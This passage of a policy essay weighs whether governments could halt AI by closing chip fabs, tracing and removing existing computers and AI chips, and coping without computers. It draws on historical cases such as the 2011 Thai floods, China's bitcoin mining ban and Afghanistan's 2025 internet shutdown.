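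They expect this to be enough today, because governments can halt production at the few sites involved if tracking fails. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds that inspectors could limit a fab to a maximum output or a list of approved designs, and confirm a shutdown from satellite images and electricity use.

Inspectors would also have to recognise AI chips. Scher and colleagues say that current AI chips stand out for their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, so monitoring them would hardly disturb the rest of the industry. They add that designs will change. A ban that identified chips by their memory would give designers a reason to use another kind of memory.

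### Older and simpler chips

Most chips need neither EUV machines nor advanced packaging. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026), an industry database, lists 1,612 fabs and production lines, 150 of which have not started volume production. Some make light sensors or simple amplifiers, so the number that make parts for computers is smaller. An earlier edition of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review puts world shipments in 2022 at 1.15 trillion chips, more than 140 per person.

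Chipmakers are spread over many countries. The contract chipmakers in TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) include UMC in Taiwan, GlobalFoundries in the United States, Hua Hong and Nexchip in China, and Tower in Israel. Other companies, such as Texas Instruments, Infineon and Renesas, run fabs for their own products.

| Step | Advanced AI chips | Older and simpler chips |
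|---|---|---|
| Design | Mostly Nvidia | Many firms in many countries |
| Printing machines | ASML only | ASML, which sold 279 older-type machines in 2025, two Japanese firms, and a few from China |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung and Intel, with China's SMIC some years behind | Dozens of firms, with the largest capacity in China |
| Memory | Three firms | The same three and several smaller ones |
| Packaging | TSMC, close to 90 per cent | Many firms in many countries |

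The governments of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could together stop nearly all production of advanced AI chips outside China, but not production of the chips used in washing machines. China has more chipmaking capacity than any other country, and DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026) describes its "good-enough" technology as increasingly powering much of the global economy. A total ban would need the consent of China and every other country with an old fab, because any country that kept making chips could supply smugglers everywhere else.

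### Gwern Branwen's case for regulating fabs

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen made the general case for control at the factory in *Slowing Moore's Law*, written mostly in the early 2010s. Moore's law is the 1965 observation that the cost of a transistor, one of the microscopic switches on a chip, falls exponentially. Branwen asked whether governments could slow this decline to delay the simulation of whole human brains, which would need enormous computing power. The essay considers only whether this would work, not whether governments should do it.

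Branwen argues first that fabs have become too expensive for all but a few companies. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010, and TSMC was planning one at $26 billion, roughly what the Manhattan Project cost in modern money. As the price rose, the number of companies able to make each generation of chips fell, from twenty at 130 nanometres to five at 22 nanometres.

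Branwen argues that regulation would not simply scatter the chip industry into smaller workshops, because large factories have an overwhelming advantage. Manufacturers make a product better and more cheaply the more of it they produce. The engineers who built an early computer at Princeton in the 1940s found that mass-market vacuum tubes were often more reliable than expensive ones made specially for long life. If regulation did scatter the industry, chips would become more expensive and progress would slow, which is what the regulator wanted.

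A competitive fab would also be hard to run in secret. One of Intel's has 400,000 square feet of nearly dust-free cleanrooms. Another took about 10.5 million hours of labour to build, and a fab can draw 60 megawatts of electricity. Illegal drug laboratories can stay small because their chemistry is simple. Chemists discovered how to make heroin more than a century ago, and people cook methamphetamine in bathrooms. Some illegal groups struggle to make even simple machines. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made nerve gas, but when it tried to manufacture 1,000 assault rifles, it produced only one that worked.

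Branwen also notes that counterfeit electronics come from legal factories, not secret ones, and that some of these factories make them during official downtime. Inspectors would probably have more trouble with off-hours production at licensed fabs than with secret fabs.

The essay is right about concentration, but its cost forecasts were too high. Branwen thought a leading fab might cost more than $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s, and quotes an industry rule that the price doubles every three or four years. Even if it doubled only every four years, a fab priced at $5 billion in 2010 would have cost about $48 billion by 2023. The Stanford review's figure for about that time was at most $20 billion, including research. Branwen also cites simple economic models in which companies would stop building better fabs between 2015 and 2025. SEMI expects them to spend $159 billion on equipment in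 2026, 29 per cent more than the year before, so regulators can't rely on rising costs to end chip manufacturing.

Governments are also paying to spread chip production across more countries. The American share of world production fell from 37 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent in 2021, and in 2022 Congress set aside $52.7 billion to regain some of it. SEMI forecasts that spending on chipmaking equipment will nearly double in the Americas in 2026 and almost triple in Europe and the Middle East. Barnett instead advises governments to keep the supply chain concentrated and to let chipmaking equipment go only to countries likely to accept inspection. The two aims conflict, because every new fab that protects a country from losing its chip supply also gives it a way to ignore a ban.

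A gentler control would leave the fabs open but limit what they make. Burns (2024), in *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, proposes a limit on how tightly manufacturers may pack transistors, mainly to save energy. A fab could comply by keeping its existing equipment, and an inspector could check a sample under a microscope. But manufacturers already get around the physical limits on a single piece of silicon by joining several pieces in one package, and they could get around a legal limit the same way. Their machines would be larger and hotter, with no limit on their total computing power.

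### China's own supply

Branwen thought China unlikely to join such a scheme. Its government depended on economic growth, protected prestige industries and saw international agreements as tools of a system biased against it. Branwen expected many of these attitudes to soften before 2040, but by then China might have mature fabs of its own.

CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* puts China three to five years behind TSMC in leading-edge processors and three to four years behind the leaders in leading-edge memory. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has no EUV machines, so it has to make advanced chips on older ASML machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. American Affairs reports that SMIC is pushing these machines beyond their intended capabilities and that the share of usable chips is often low and inconsistent.

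According to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), Chinese companies build about five DUV machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. These figures seem to cover only the more capable type of DUV machine, since ASML sold 279 of all types. China also has a prototype EUV machine, but it has not yet produced a chip.

In the second quarter of 2026, SMIC's revenue rose 20 per cent on the previous quarter, and it had 5.4 per cent of the contract chipmaking market, against Samsung's 5.9 per cent. According to the 2026 Stanford review, Western controls are likely to hold China back in the short term but leave it less vulnerable to Western pressure later. If so, each year of controls without an agreement makes that pressure less likely to persuade China to accept one.

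China's fabs would matter even if China signed. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join the agreement they propose, build up its own supply of AI chips and then withdraw. Its fabs could go on producing chips for many years. Closing fabs would guard against this better than monitoring them.

### Chips made at home and in universities

If every commercial fab closed, people could still build computers, though only very weak ones. The American hobbyist Sam Zeloof made working chips in his parents' garage with second-hand laboratory equipment. University researchers have built processors from materials other than silicon. James Newman, a hobbyist in Cambridge, England, built a computer about ten metres long from individual factory-made transistors.

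| Device | Year | Transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Zeloof's first chip | 2018 | 6 |
| Zeloof's second chip | 2021 | 100 |
| Intel 4004, the first commercial microprocessor | 1971 | 2,300 |
| Fudan University's molybdenum disulphide processor | 2025 | 5,900 |
| MIT's carbon nanotube processor | 2019 | Over 14,000 |
| Newman's Megaprocessor | 2016 | 42,300 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 80 billion |

Machines built in workshops would not matter much for AI. Suppose a workshop could build one that did a million operations a second, which is generous, because a home computer of about 1980 was slower. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take it 10^18 seconds, or about 30 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Finishing in one year would take about 30 billion such machines.

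A total ban still forbids these machines, and some slow computers are useful. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, did about 5,000 additions a second, and the army used it to calculate artillery tables and to work on the hydrogen bomb. A government that feared the military uses of computers would have to watch electronics workshops as well as fabs, while one that feared only large AI models could ignore garage chipmaking like Zeloof's.

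### How long the existing machines would last

If production stopped, the machines already in use would wear out over years. A simple formula describes this:

S(t) = S0 e^(-t/L)

S0 is the number of machines when production stops, S(t) is the number still working t years later, L is their average life in years, and e is about 2.718. The formula assumes that the same share of the surviving machines fails each year, whatever their age.

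With an illustrative average life of six years, half the machines stop working within about four years (6 × ln 2). After six years, 37 per cent still work. Losing 95 per cent takes eighteen years (6 × ln 20).

The long tail depends on the assumption about how long machines last. If every machine lasted exactly six years and their ages were evenly spread, half would be gone after three years and all of them after six. Real machines fall somewhere between that case and the earlier assumption. The storage company Backblaze reported in 2013 that its hard drives failed at 5.1 per cent a year in their first eighteen months, 1.4 per cent a year in the next eighteen and 11.8 per cent in the fourth year. About 80 per cent were still working after four years.

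AI chips may last longer than six years. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty processors and chip memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days, equivalent to faults in about 9 per cent of the chips a year. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, the average life would have been eleven years, and many faults do not. However, these chips were fairly new, and older ones may fail more often.

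Today's replacement habits are also a poor guide to how long machines would last under a production ban, because owners usually scrap a working computer when a better one comes out. With nothing better coming out, they would keep the old one, run it less hard and repair it. If workshops could revive half of all failed machines, the average life in the formula would double to twelve years, and losing 95 per cent of machines would take 36 years. Workshops could also build one working machine from the parts of two broken ones, until the parts ran out.

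The figures are worse for AI. Suppose, in another invented case, that someone hides 10,000 H100s with an average life of six years. The hoard would take about 39 years to shrink to 16 chips, the most that the MIRI draft would let anyone keep. Wear removes about 15 per cent of the chips each year, but if research continues at the draft's estimated rate of algorithmic progress, each remaining chip does the work of three the following year. The hoard's effective power therefore grows about 2.5 times a year. It shrinks only if progress falls below about 18 per cent a year, which is slower than any published estimate.

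Even if a government closes every fab overnight, existing machines will disappear gradually as they wear out, giving their owners years to adapt. But the government cannot choose which machines fail first, and a hospital's may fail before a casino's.

### The Thai floods of 2011

The floods in Thailand in October 2011 give some idea of what happens when production is interrupted. They hit an area that made about a quarter of the world's hard drives. Western Digital restarted one flooded plant in December, but others stayed shut until the following March, and world shipments did not recover until September 2012.

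Prices took longer to recover. According to Backblaze's records, which Branwen quotes, storage cost 4 cents a gigabyte in September 2011, rose as high as 6 cents, and returned to 4 cents only in September 2013. Forecasters had expected a recovery within three months to a year. Losing part of the supply for less than a year had interrupted a thirty-year decline in prices for two years.

Branwen thinks the lasting damage was greater. He assumed that the price of storage halves every year, and so predicted that a dollar would buy 79 gigabytes by August 2014. It bought 33. But the assumption was too optimistic even before the floods. Backblaze's costs fell by 45 per cent in the two years to January 2011, and halving every year would have cut them by 75 per cent. Mergers had also reduced the industry to three manufacturers, which had less reason to cut prices. The floods clearly caused the jump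 in price, but it is much less clear that they caused the slow progress afterwards.

Shipments recovered within a year because customers wanted drives and manufacturers were free to rebuild. Regulators enforcing a production ban have to keep manufacturers from meeting that demand for as long as the ban lasts.

### Licensing gunsmiths in Tokugawa Japan

The best-known attempt to resist such demand by controlling manufacture took place in Japan, and Branwen cites it as evidence that political will can make a technology decline. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns there in 1543. Japanese smiths copied them, and armies used thousands of them in the civil wars of the following decades. The Tokugawa family won those wars and ruled from 1603 to 1868.

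Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) popularised the usual story. From 1607 the Japanese government concentrated gunmaking in the town of Nagahama and required its permission for every order, then approved few orders except its own. When smiths ran short of work and began to leave, it paid them salaries whether or not they made guns. Output dwindled over the following century. Because the government controlled a few skilled workshops and could afford to keep them idle, it did not need to ban guns outright. A modern state could pay the owner of a fab in the same way, but it would cost far more.

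Historians of Japan have disputed much of this. David Howell has shown that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them to drive wild boar and deer off their crops, and that officials registered and licensed these guns more than they removed them. A simpler explanation for the fall in orders is peace, since lords who were no longer fighting one another had little reason to buy weapons. The country also restricted foreign trade and faced no invasion, so it could safely let its guns become outdated. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese lords began to buy and make modern guns in large numbers.

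## Finding and removing the machines that exist

Closing every fab would leave existing computers in place. A government that cannot wait decades for them to wear out would have to find and remove them. How hard that is depends mostly on which machines it targets.

### How many machines there are

Nobody keeps a world register of computers. People use about 7 billion smartphones and 1.5 billion personal computers, according to industry estimates. Controllers, the small computers inside appliances, cars and factory equipment, are much harder to count. Manufacturers ship about 30 billion a year, so 100 billion in working order is a reasonable guess, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

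The count of AI chips is better, because a few companies sell them at high prices and report their revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and puts total sales at 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The top of Epoch's 90 per cent range is typically about twice the bottom. The count leaves out smaller manufacturers and does not subtract chips that owners have scrapped.

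Multiplying the number of machines by their speed gives a rough idea of where the world's computing power is. The speeds below are for 8-bit arithmetic, and those for ordinary machines are assumptions.

| | Number | Operations a second, each | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 20.2 million H100-equivalents | 2 × 10^15 | 73 per cent |
| Personal computers | 1.5 billion | 5 × 10^12 | 14 per cent |
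| Smartphones | 7 billion | 10^12 | 13 per cent |
| Controllers | 100 billion | 10^8 | 0.02 per cent |

Even if ordinary machines were three times as fast as estimated, AI chips would still have nearly half the total. Their share is also growing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, AI computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the share in the table would reach nearly nine-tenths by the end of 2026.

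Few companies own these chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025. In September 2026 the 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held an estimated 44 per cent of AI computing power. A few teams of inspectors could visit 86 sites in a month. An H100 chip costs about $30,000 and draws 700 watts, whereas a controller may cost less than a dollar and run on a thousandth of a watt. Most people could not say how many controllers they own.

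*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds a similar contrast within AI. It estimates that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Detailed rules on mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons, face much greater political obstacles.

### Searching for AI chips

The MIRI draft aims to bring every set of chips above its 16-chip limit into a monitored site. Owners could keep their chips and still use them for permitted work. Most sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are, while owners of fewer than 1,000 would have to move their chips to a shared facility. Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters. They rate each search method by the size of cluster it can find. The last column of the table lists the methods they consider very useful to a government searching its own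 territory.

| H100-equivalents in cluster | Time to do 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration | Very useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Mandatory reporting, inspections, compensation, interviews, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
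| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Mandatory reporting, compensation, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, each deadline falls at or just before the time when a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden training run started on the first day. Only the very largest clusters could finish before their deadlines. The ratings are the drafters' judgements and have no error rates, but some error rates are available from other work.

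**Sales records.** Governments would collect several years of records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to their owners. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of small known companies and unknown buyers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so records from the suppliers of those parts could also reveal undeclared sites.

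Smuggling can make the records badly wrong. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world total, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press reports account for nearly 300,000. The rest depends on a guess about how much smuggling is discovered. Epoch's central guess is a quarter, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Comparing records with a physical count can reduce the error. In one case that journalists investigated, a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites, which does not prove where the others went.

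**Registration and compensation.** Owners would have to declare any cluster above the limit, and officials would check the declarations against sales records. The government could buy the chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them to a monitored site. It would also buy broken chips at a lower price and destroy them so that nobody repairs them. The drafters expect payment to work best for small clusters. At their 2025 price, a million H100s would cost about $31 billion, less than the $38 billion that Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives for a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment.

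Large AI data centres are recognisable in satellite images because they have cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. One researcher, Joshua Clymer, built a program to search for them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that. Cooling for 10,000 H100s stands out because they fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The cooling at a site with 1,000 H100s is less distinctive, because it uses the same sort of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket.

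Images can also show roughly how much computing a site does. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans, and expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80% of the time. For a Google building in Omaha, the method almost exactly matched the cooling capacity in a permit document. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts because the analysts had mistaken one kind of cooler for another. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee with what the companies had announced, and found discrepancies. That report concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Ordinary overhead photographs don't show which chips are inside a site.

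**Electricity.** A data centre draws a large and nearly constant load, which utility records would show. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. Scher and colleagues would also send inspectors to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use as much power. But 100 H100s draw about 100 kilowatts, as do millions of ordinary commercial buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that chips keep getting more efficient, so the same amount of computing gets harder to find this way each year. It recommends that governments track the chips rather than look for the buildings.

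**Inspections.** A large data centre is easy to recognise from the inside, so inspectors who enter one are unlikely to misidentify it. The draft treaty gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site and allows at most 20 such visits a year in each country. Inspectors could therefore check specific suspicions but not search at random. The treaty's executive council would also have to approve each visit by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block a search of its own territory.

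**Whistleblowers.** Builders, technicians, suppliers and researchers all know about a data centre, and any of them may report it. If each insider has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year is 87 per cent with 200 insiders and 5 per cent with five. The draft offers whistleblowers protection and asylum but no money, because a state might see payment as bribing its citizens to defect.

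Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable and that detection gets much harder below that. They acknowledge that this figure rests on one piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better, but 10,000 is about 600 times the draft's limit. Between the two sizes, a government would depend on paperwork and informants, and nobody has tested whether officials could register every cluster above 1,000 in ten days. Epoch AI's own project, which has no legal power to demand records, covered an estimated 46 per cent of AI computing power on 3 December 2026 (range 30 to 79 per cent). Governments that controlled chip production would need to do this search only once, because no new chips could reach unmonitored sites.

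### Searching for ordinary computers

Most of these methods fail for phones and washing machines. No satellite or electricity meter can pick out a laptop, and sales records don't show who has a machine after the buyer resells it or gives it to their children. The remaining methods are paying owners to hand in their machines, requiring registration, and searching homes.

The world has about 2 billion households. If each inspector searched five homes a day for 250 days a year, 1.6 million inspectors, a huge but imaginable force, could visit every home once in a year. If each visit found 90 per cent of the computers in a home, one round would leave a tenth of them. Four rounds would leave one in 10,000, but only if each inspector had the same 90 per cent chance of finding a computer that earlier inspectors had missed. In practice, a second inspector would probably overlook the same computers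 as the first, such as the controller inside a boiler.

Paying owners would bring in some machines without a search. Australia bought about 650,000 newly banned guns from their owners in 1996 and 1997. Nobody knew exactly how many such guns there had been, so estimates of the share Australia collected vary widely. A buyback of computers would have the same problem. At an assumed average of $100 each, 10 billion devices would cost $1 trillion.

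In 1983, Nicolae Ceaușescu's government in Romania tried registration on a smaller scale, with a decree on typewriters. Owners needed permission from the police, who could refuse anyone they considered a danger to public order. They also had to supply a sample of the machine's type every year. Each typewriter has small quirks in its letters, so the police could trace an anonymous leaflet to the machine that produced it by comparing it with the samples.

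The decree made typewriter owners answerable for what they wrote, rather than trying to get rid of the machines. It relied on the marks that a typewriter left on the page. There is no good measure of how many owners complied or how many leaflets the decree prevented. The nearest modern equivalent is the serial number that a phone sends to its network. This would make phones easier to register than typewriters were, but it would not help with the controller in a washing machine, which transmits nothing.

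### What the remaining machines could do

If a total ban covered 10 billion devices and governments removed 99.99 per cent of them, a success rate few policies achieve, a million devices would remain.

A million phones, each doing 10^12 operations a second, together do 10^18, about as much as 500 H100s. A million H100s do 2,000 times more. At half of full speed, the H100s would complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 17 minutes and the phones would take 23 days. The phones are less of a concern than this comparison implies because getting them to work together would be hard.

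At each step of training, every machine works out how the model's numbers should change, sends its result to the others, and waits for the combined answer before going on. For a fairly small model of 10 billion numbers at two bytes each, each result is 20 gigabytes. A link of 400 gigabits a second, typical of an AI data centre, carries that in 0.4 seconds. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second takes 8,000 seconds, or more than two hours. Over 100,000 steps, the exchanges take 11 hours in the data centre and 25 years between homes. Adding more phones does not help, because each exchange takes just as long.

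This calculation is simplified. Real systems compress what they send. Researchers are also working on methods that exchange results less often, which is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research into training across separate sites. But many phones could not hold such a model in memory.

Connection speed matters much less when the work splits into independent pieces. In 2020, volunteers' home computers running Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, together passed 10^18 operations a second, more than any single supercomputer of the time. Other work needs only one machine. A phone with the assumed speed is about 200 million times as fast as ENIAC, which helped to design the hydrogen bomb. A million scattered phones are a small risk if the government fears only large AI models, but each one is a failure of the ban if it fears what a single computer can do.

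The same rate of success with AI chips would leave about 2,000 H100-equivalents. Together in one building, they could do 10^24 FLOP in six days, while a separate group of sixteen would take two years. Inspectors enforcing the MIRI draft can therefore miss many chips if they prevent anyone from gathering them, whereas those enforcing a total ban have to find every one.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

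China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is the closest thing to a real test of finding and removing machines. Miners earn bitcoin, a digital currency, by running machines that guess numbers until a guess fits a formula. The total number of guesses per second is called the hashrate, and analysts measure it in exahashes (10^18 guesses) per second. Each machine can guess on its own, so miners lose little by spreading their machines out.

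China had 75.5 per cent of the world's hashrate in September 2019 and 46 per cent in April 2021, according to Fortune (2021) and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which compiles the figures. The government announced its crackdown in May 2021. The world's hashrate fell by 38 per cent in June, and China's reported share was zero in July and August. Its reported share was back up to 22.3 per cent in September and was 21.1 per cent in January 2022, second only to the United States.

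The reported zero for China was probably wrong. The Cambridge researchers get their data from mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings. The pools infer where members are from their internet connections, which do not always show a miner's true location. The data gave Germany 3 per cent of world mining and Ireland 2 per cent, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) argues that nobody could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. More likely, many Chinese miners never stopped, and the data placed them in other countries for two months.

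The fall in the world's hashrate is better evidence that the ban had some effect, because measuring it doesn't require knowing where miners are. Cambridge's figures imply a world total of about 149 exahashes per second in January 2021. If the total was similar in April, China had roughly 70 before the ban and about 40 in January 2022. By this rough estimate, China, one of the world's most powerful police states, removed about two-fifths of a conspicuous industry that uses a lot of electricity in seven months.

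Many of the machines went abroad. Kazakhstan had 18 per cent of world mining by August 2021, and the American share rose from 22 to 35 per cent between June and August. By December the world's hashrate had almost recovered. A worldwide ban would leave nowhere to send machines, so in this respect China's experience may understate how effective a ban could be.

The latest figures come from Hashrate Index, whose *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* put China's share at 14.1 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. An update in 2026 put it at 12 per cent. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* explains that the estimates combine pool data with sales of mining machines and the use of their control software, so they are not strictly comparable with Cambridge's. Although China's share has fallen, its hashrate at the end of 2025 was about 145 exahashes, twice what it was before the ban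 and nearly as much as the whole world had in January 2021. Newer machines are much faster, so China does not necessarily have twice as many.

Miners have to report their guesses to a public network to get paid, so researchers can measure the world total even when they cannot find the machines. Most other forbidden computers would do private work for their owners and would not appear in any such figures. Machines that train AI are harder to scatter than mining machines because they need fast links to each other.

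### Programs and model weights

Removing a machine does not remove every copy of the programs it ran. A trained AI model consists of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, which people can copy like any other file. DeepSeek published the 671 billion weights of its V3 model, so anyone can download them. At one byte each, they fit on an ordinary hard drive. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so nine could hold the whole model, well within the 16-chip limit.

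In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If a government closed every large data centre, people would therefore still have copies of models about as good at hacking as the best ones from half a year earlier. The government could not recall these copies, because an owner can prove that they handed in a chip but not that they kept no copy of a file.

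Model weights need a machine to run them and digital storage to hold them. DeepSeek-V3 would fill 671 million pages if printed at 1,000 numbers to a page. If a total ban destroyed every drive and memory chip, it would also destroy today's large models, and people would have to train them again from the start. Ordinary programs are short enough to survive on paper. In 1995 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann published the source code of his encryption program PGP as a book, because export rules restricted the software, and volunteers abroad later scanned a printed version back into computers. A government that wanted a total ban to last would have to think about programming manuals, as the Erewhonians did about treatises on mechanics.

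## What stops working when computers are removed

If a government removed every computer, power stations, banks and hospitals would lose theirs. All three ran without computers within living memory, but they served fewer people then and used equipment that factories have mostly stopped making.

### Going back to manual work

**Electricity.** The other systems all need power, so a failed grid would stop them even if their staff could otherwise run them by hand. Grid operators have to keep generation equal to consumption from second to second. If consumption exceeds generation, the generators slow down, and protective equipment disconnects power stations and customers to prevent damage. Computers now measure the flows, adjust the generators and open switches when a line fails. Until the 1960s, engineers did this with mechanical governors, electromechanical relays and dispatchers on the telephone.

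Crews can still operate some grids by hand. In December 2015 hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand, and restored power within about six hours, but the rest of the national grid was still working normally. Solar panels and modern wind turbines, which supplied about 15 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, have no manual mode, because electronic converters match their output to the grid.

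**Water.** A waterworks needs pumps, valves and a steady dose of chlorine, and operators can control all three by hand if they have electricity. In November 2023 hackers disabled the controller of a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched to manual operation, and customers still had water.

Food shops' tills count what customers buy, and software uses the counts to order more, so the shops hold little spare stock. Clerks could do the ordering, as they did before supermarkets began scanning barcodes in 1974. After hackers attacked the British retailer Marks & Spencer in April 2025, its staff tracked food with pen and paper. Some shelves went empty, and the company expected to lose about £300 million in profit.

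Most diesel engines built since the 1990s need a small computer to control the fuel, so a total ban would immobilise most lorries and many farm tractors on the day it took effect. If, for example, a country needed 500,000 lorries and could build 50,000 a year with mechanical fuel injection, replacing the fleet would take ten years.

**Payments.** People could return to cash and cheques, but large volumes can overwhelm the clerks who process them. When a strike closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970, people went on paying with cheques that no bank could clear. Shopkeepers and publicans knew their customers well enough to judge whose cheques to accept. But Ireland had only about 3 million people, and they expected the banks to reopen and honour the cheques. The New York Stock Exchange closed on Wednesdays for the second half of 1968 because brokers could not keep up with the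 paperwork for about 13 million shares a day. The exchange now trades more than a billion shares a day.

**Hospitals.** In 2008 only about one American hospital in ten had a basic electronic record system, so many doctors and nurses remember paper charts. Returning to them is still costly. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals forced onto manual procedures by a cyberattack stay on them for more than 24 days on average, at an average cost of $10 million. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* reports that the WannaCry attack of 2017 made British hospitals cancel almost 20,000 appointments in four days. Some care never had a manual form. A CT scanner computes its picture from many X-ray measurements, so without computers surgeons would have to go back to plain X-rays and exploratory operations.

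The times in the table are rough guesses. All but the first assume a working power supply.

| System | Last run mostly by hand | What a return would take | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1950s | About five staff for each substation that needs someone there round the clock; mechanical governors and relays | 10 to 20 |
| Water | 1970s | More operators, hand-set chlorinators, chemical test kits | 2 to 5 |
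| Food | 1970s | Lorries and tractors without computers, order clerks, bigger warehouses | 10 or more |
| Payments | 1950s | Clerks, ledgers, adding machines, more cash | 5 to 10 |
| Hospitals | 2000s for records | Paper charts, X-ray film, mechanical ventilators | 1 to 5, but never for CT |

These times would get longer if a government waited, because the people who know the old methods are dying. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, retired workers came back to help run some of its plants by hand, but few people who ran a power grid by telephone in the 1950s are still alive.

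### Human computers

All these systems would also need people to do their arithmetic. In 1938 the American government opened the Mathematical Tables Project in New York, which hired unemployed people and had about 450 human computers at its peak. Many had little schooling. The mathematician Gertrude Blanch broke each calculation into steps so simple that one group might do nothing but add, and she built checks into the worksheets. The project published more than two dozen volumes of mathematical tables, and scientists valued their accuracy for decades.

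A few mathematicians could get reliable results from hundreds of untrained people, but only slowly. In the 1940s, a person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to work out the path of one artillery shell. A firing table for one gun took about 3,000 such paths, or 60,000 hours, about thirty years' work for one person. The army's ENIAC computer took about 30 seconds for each path and could have done all 3,000 in about 25 hours.

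Some calculations, such as weather forecasts, are worthless if they arrive late. During the First World War, the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson spent about six weeks calculating a six-hour forecast, and it was badly wrong. He later estimated that 64,000 people would be needed to keep pace with the world's weather. Without computers, forecasters would have to go back to hand-drawn charts and experience, which gave tolerable forecasts for about a day ahead.

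A total ban would allow desk calculators, since they store no instructions. But manufacturers stopped making mechanical ones in the 1970s, so somebody would have to start production again.

### The Afghan internet shutdown

Afghanistan's Taliban government came close to suddenly removing computers in autumn 2025, although it cut off networks and left people their machines. The supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, ordered the fibre-optic network shut down, beginning with Balkh province on 15 September. A provincial spokesman said the aim was to "prevent vice". Afghanistan International's *Taliban Leader’s Internet Shutdown Order Deemed Final* (2025) reports that senior officials, including the central bank chief, had already travelled to Kandahar to warn Akhundzada that the government itself depended on online systems.

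Exemptions began within days. When banking faltered in the city of Mazar-i-Sharif, the governor exempted banks and the national identity office. Cloudflare's *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions* cites a report of a partial restoration in Kandahar, limited to links for key government offices.

Afghanistan's internet shutdown spread to the whole country at 5 p.m. on 29 September 2025. For 48 hours nobody could use the internet, make a mobile call or send a text message. *Out of reach* (2025) describes what 111 people interviewed by the United Nations mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA) went through during the shutdowns. Almost all banks closed. Hundreds of lorries waited at one crossing from Iran because customs officers could not process their records. CBS News (2025) reported that flights stopped as air traffic control systems went offline.

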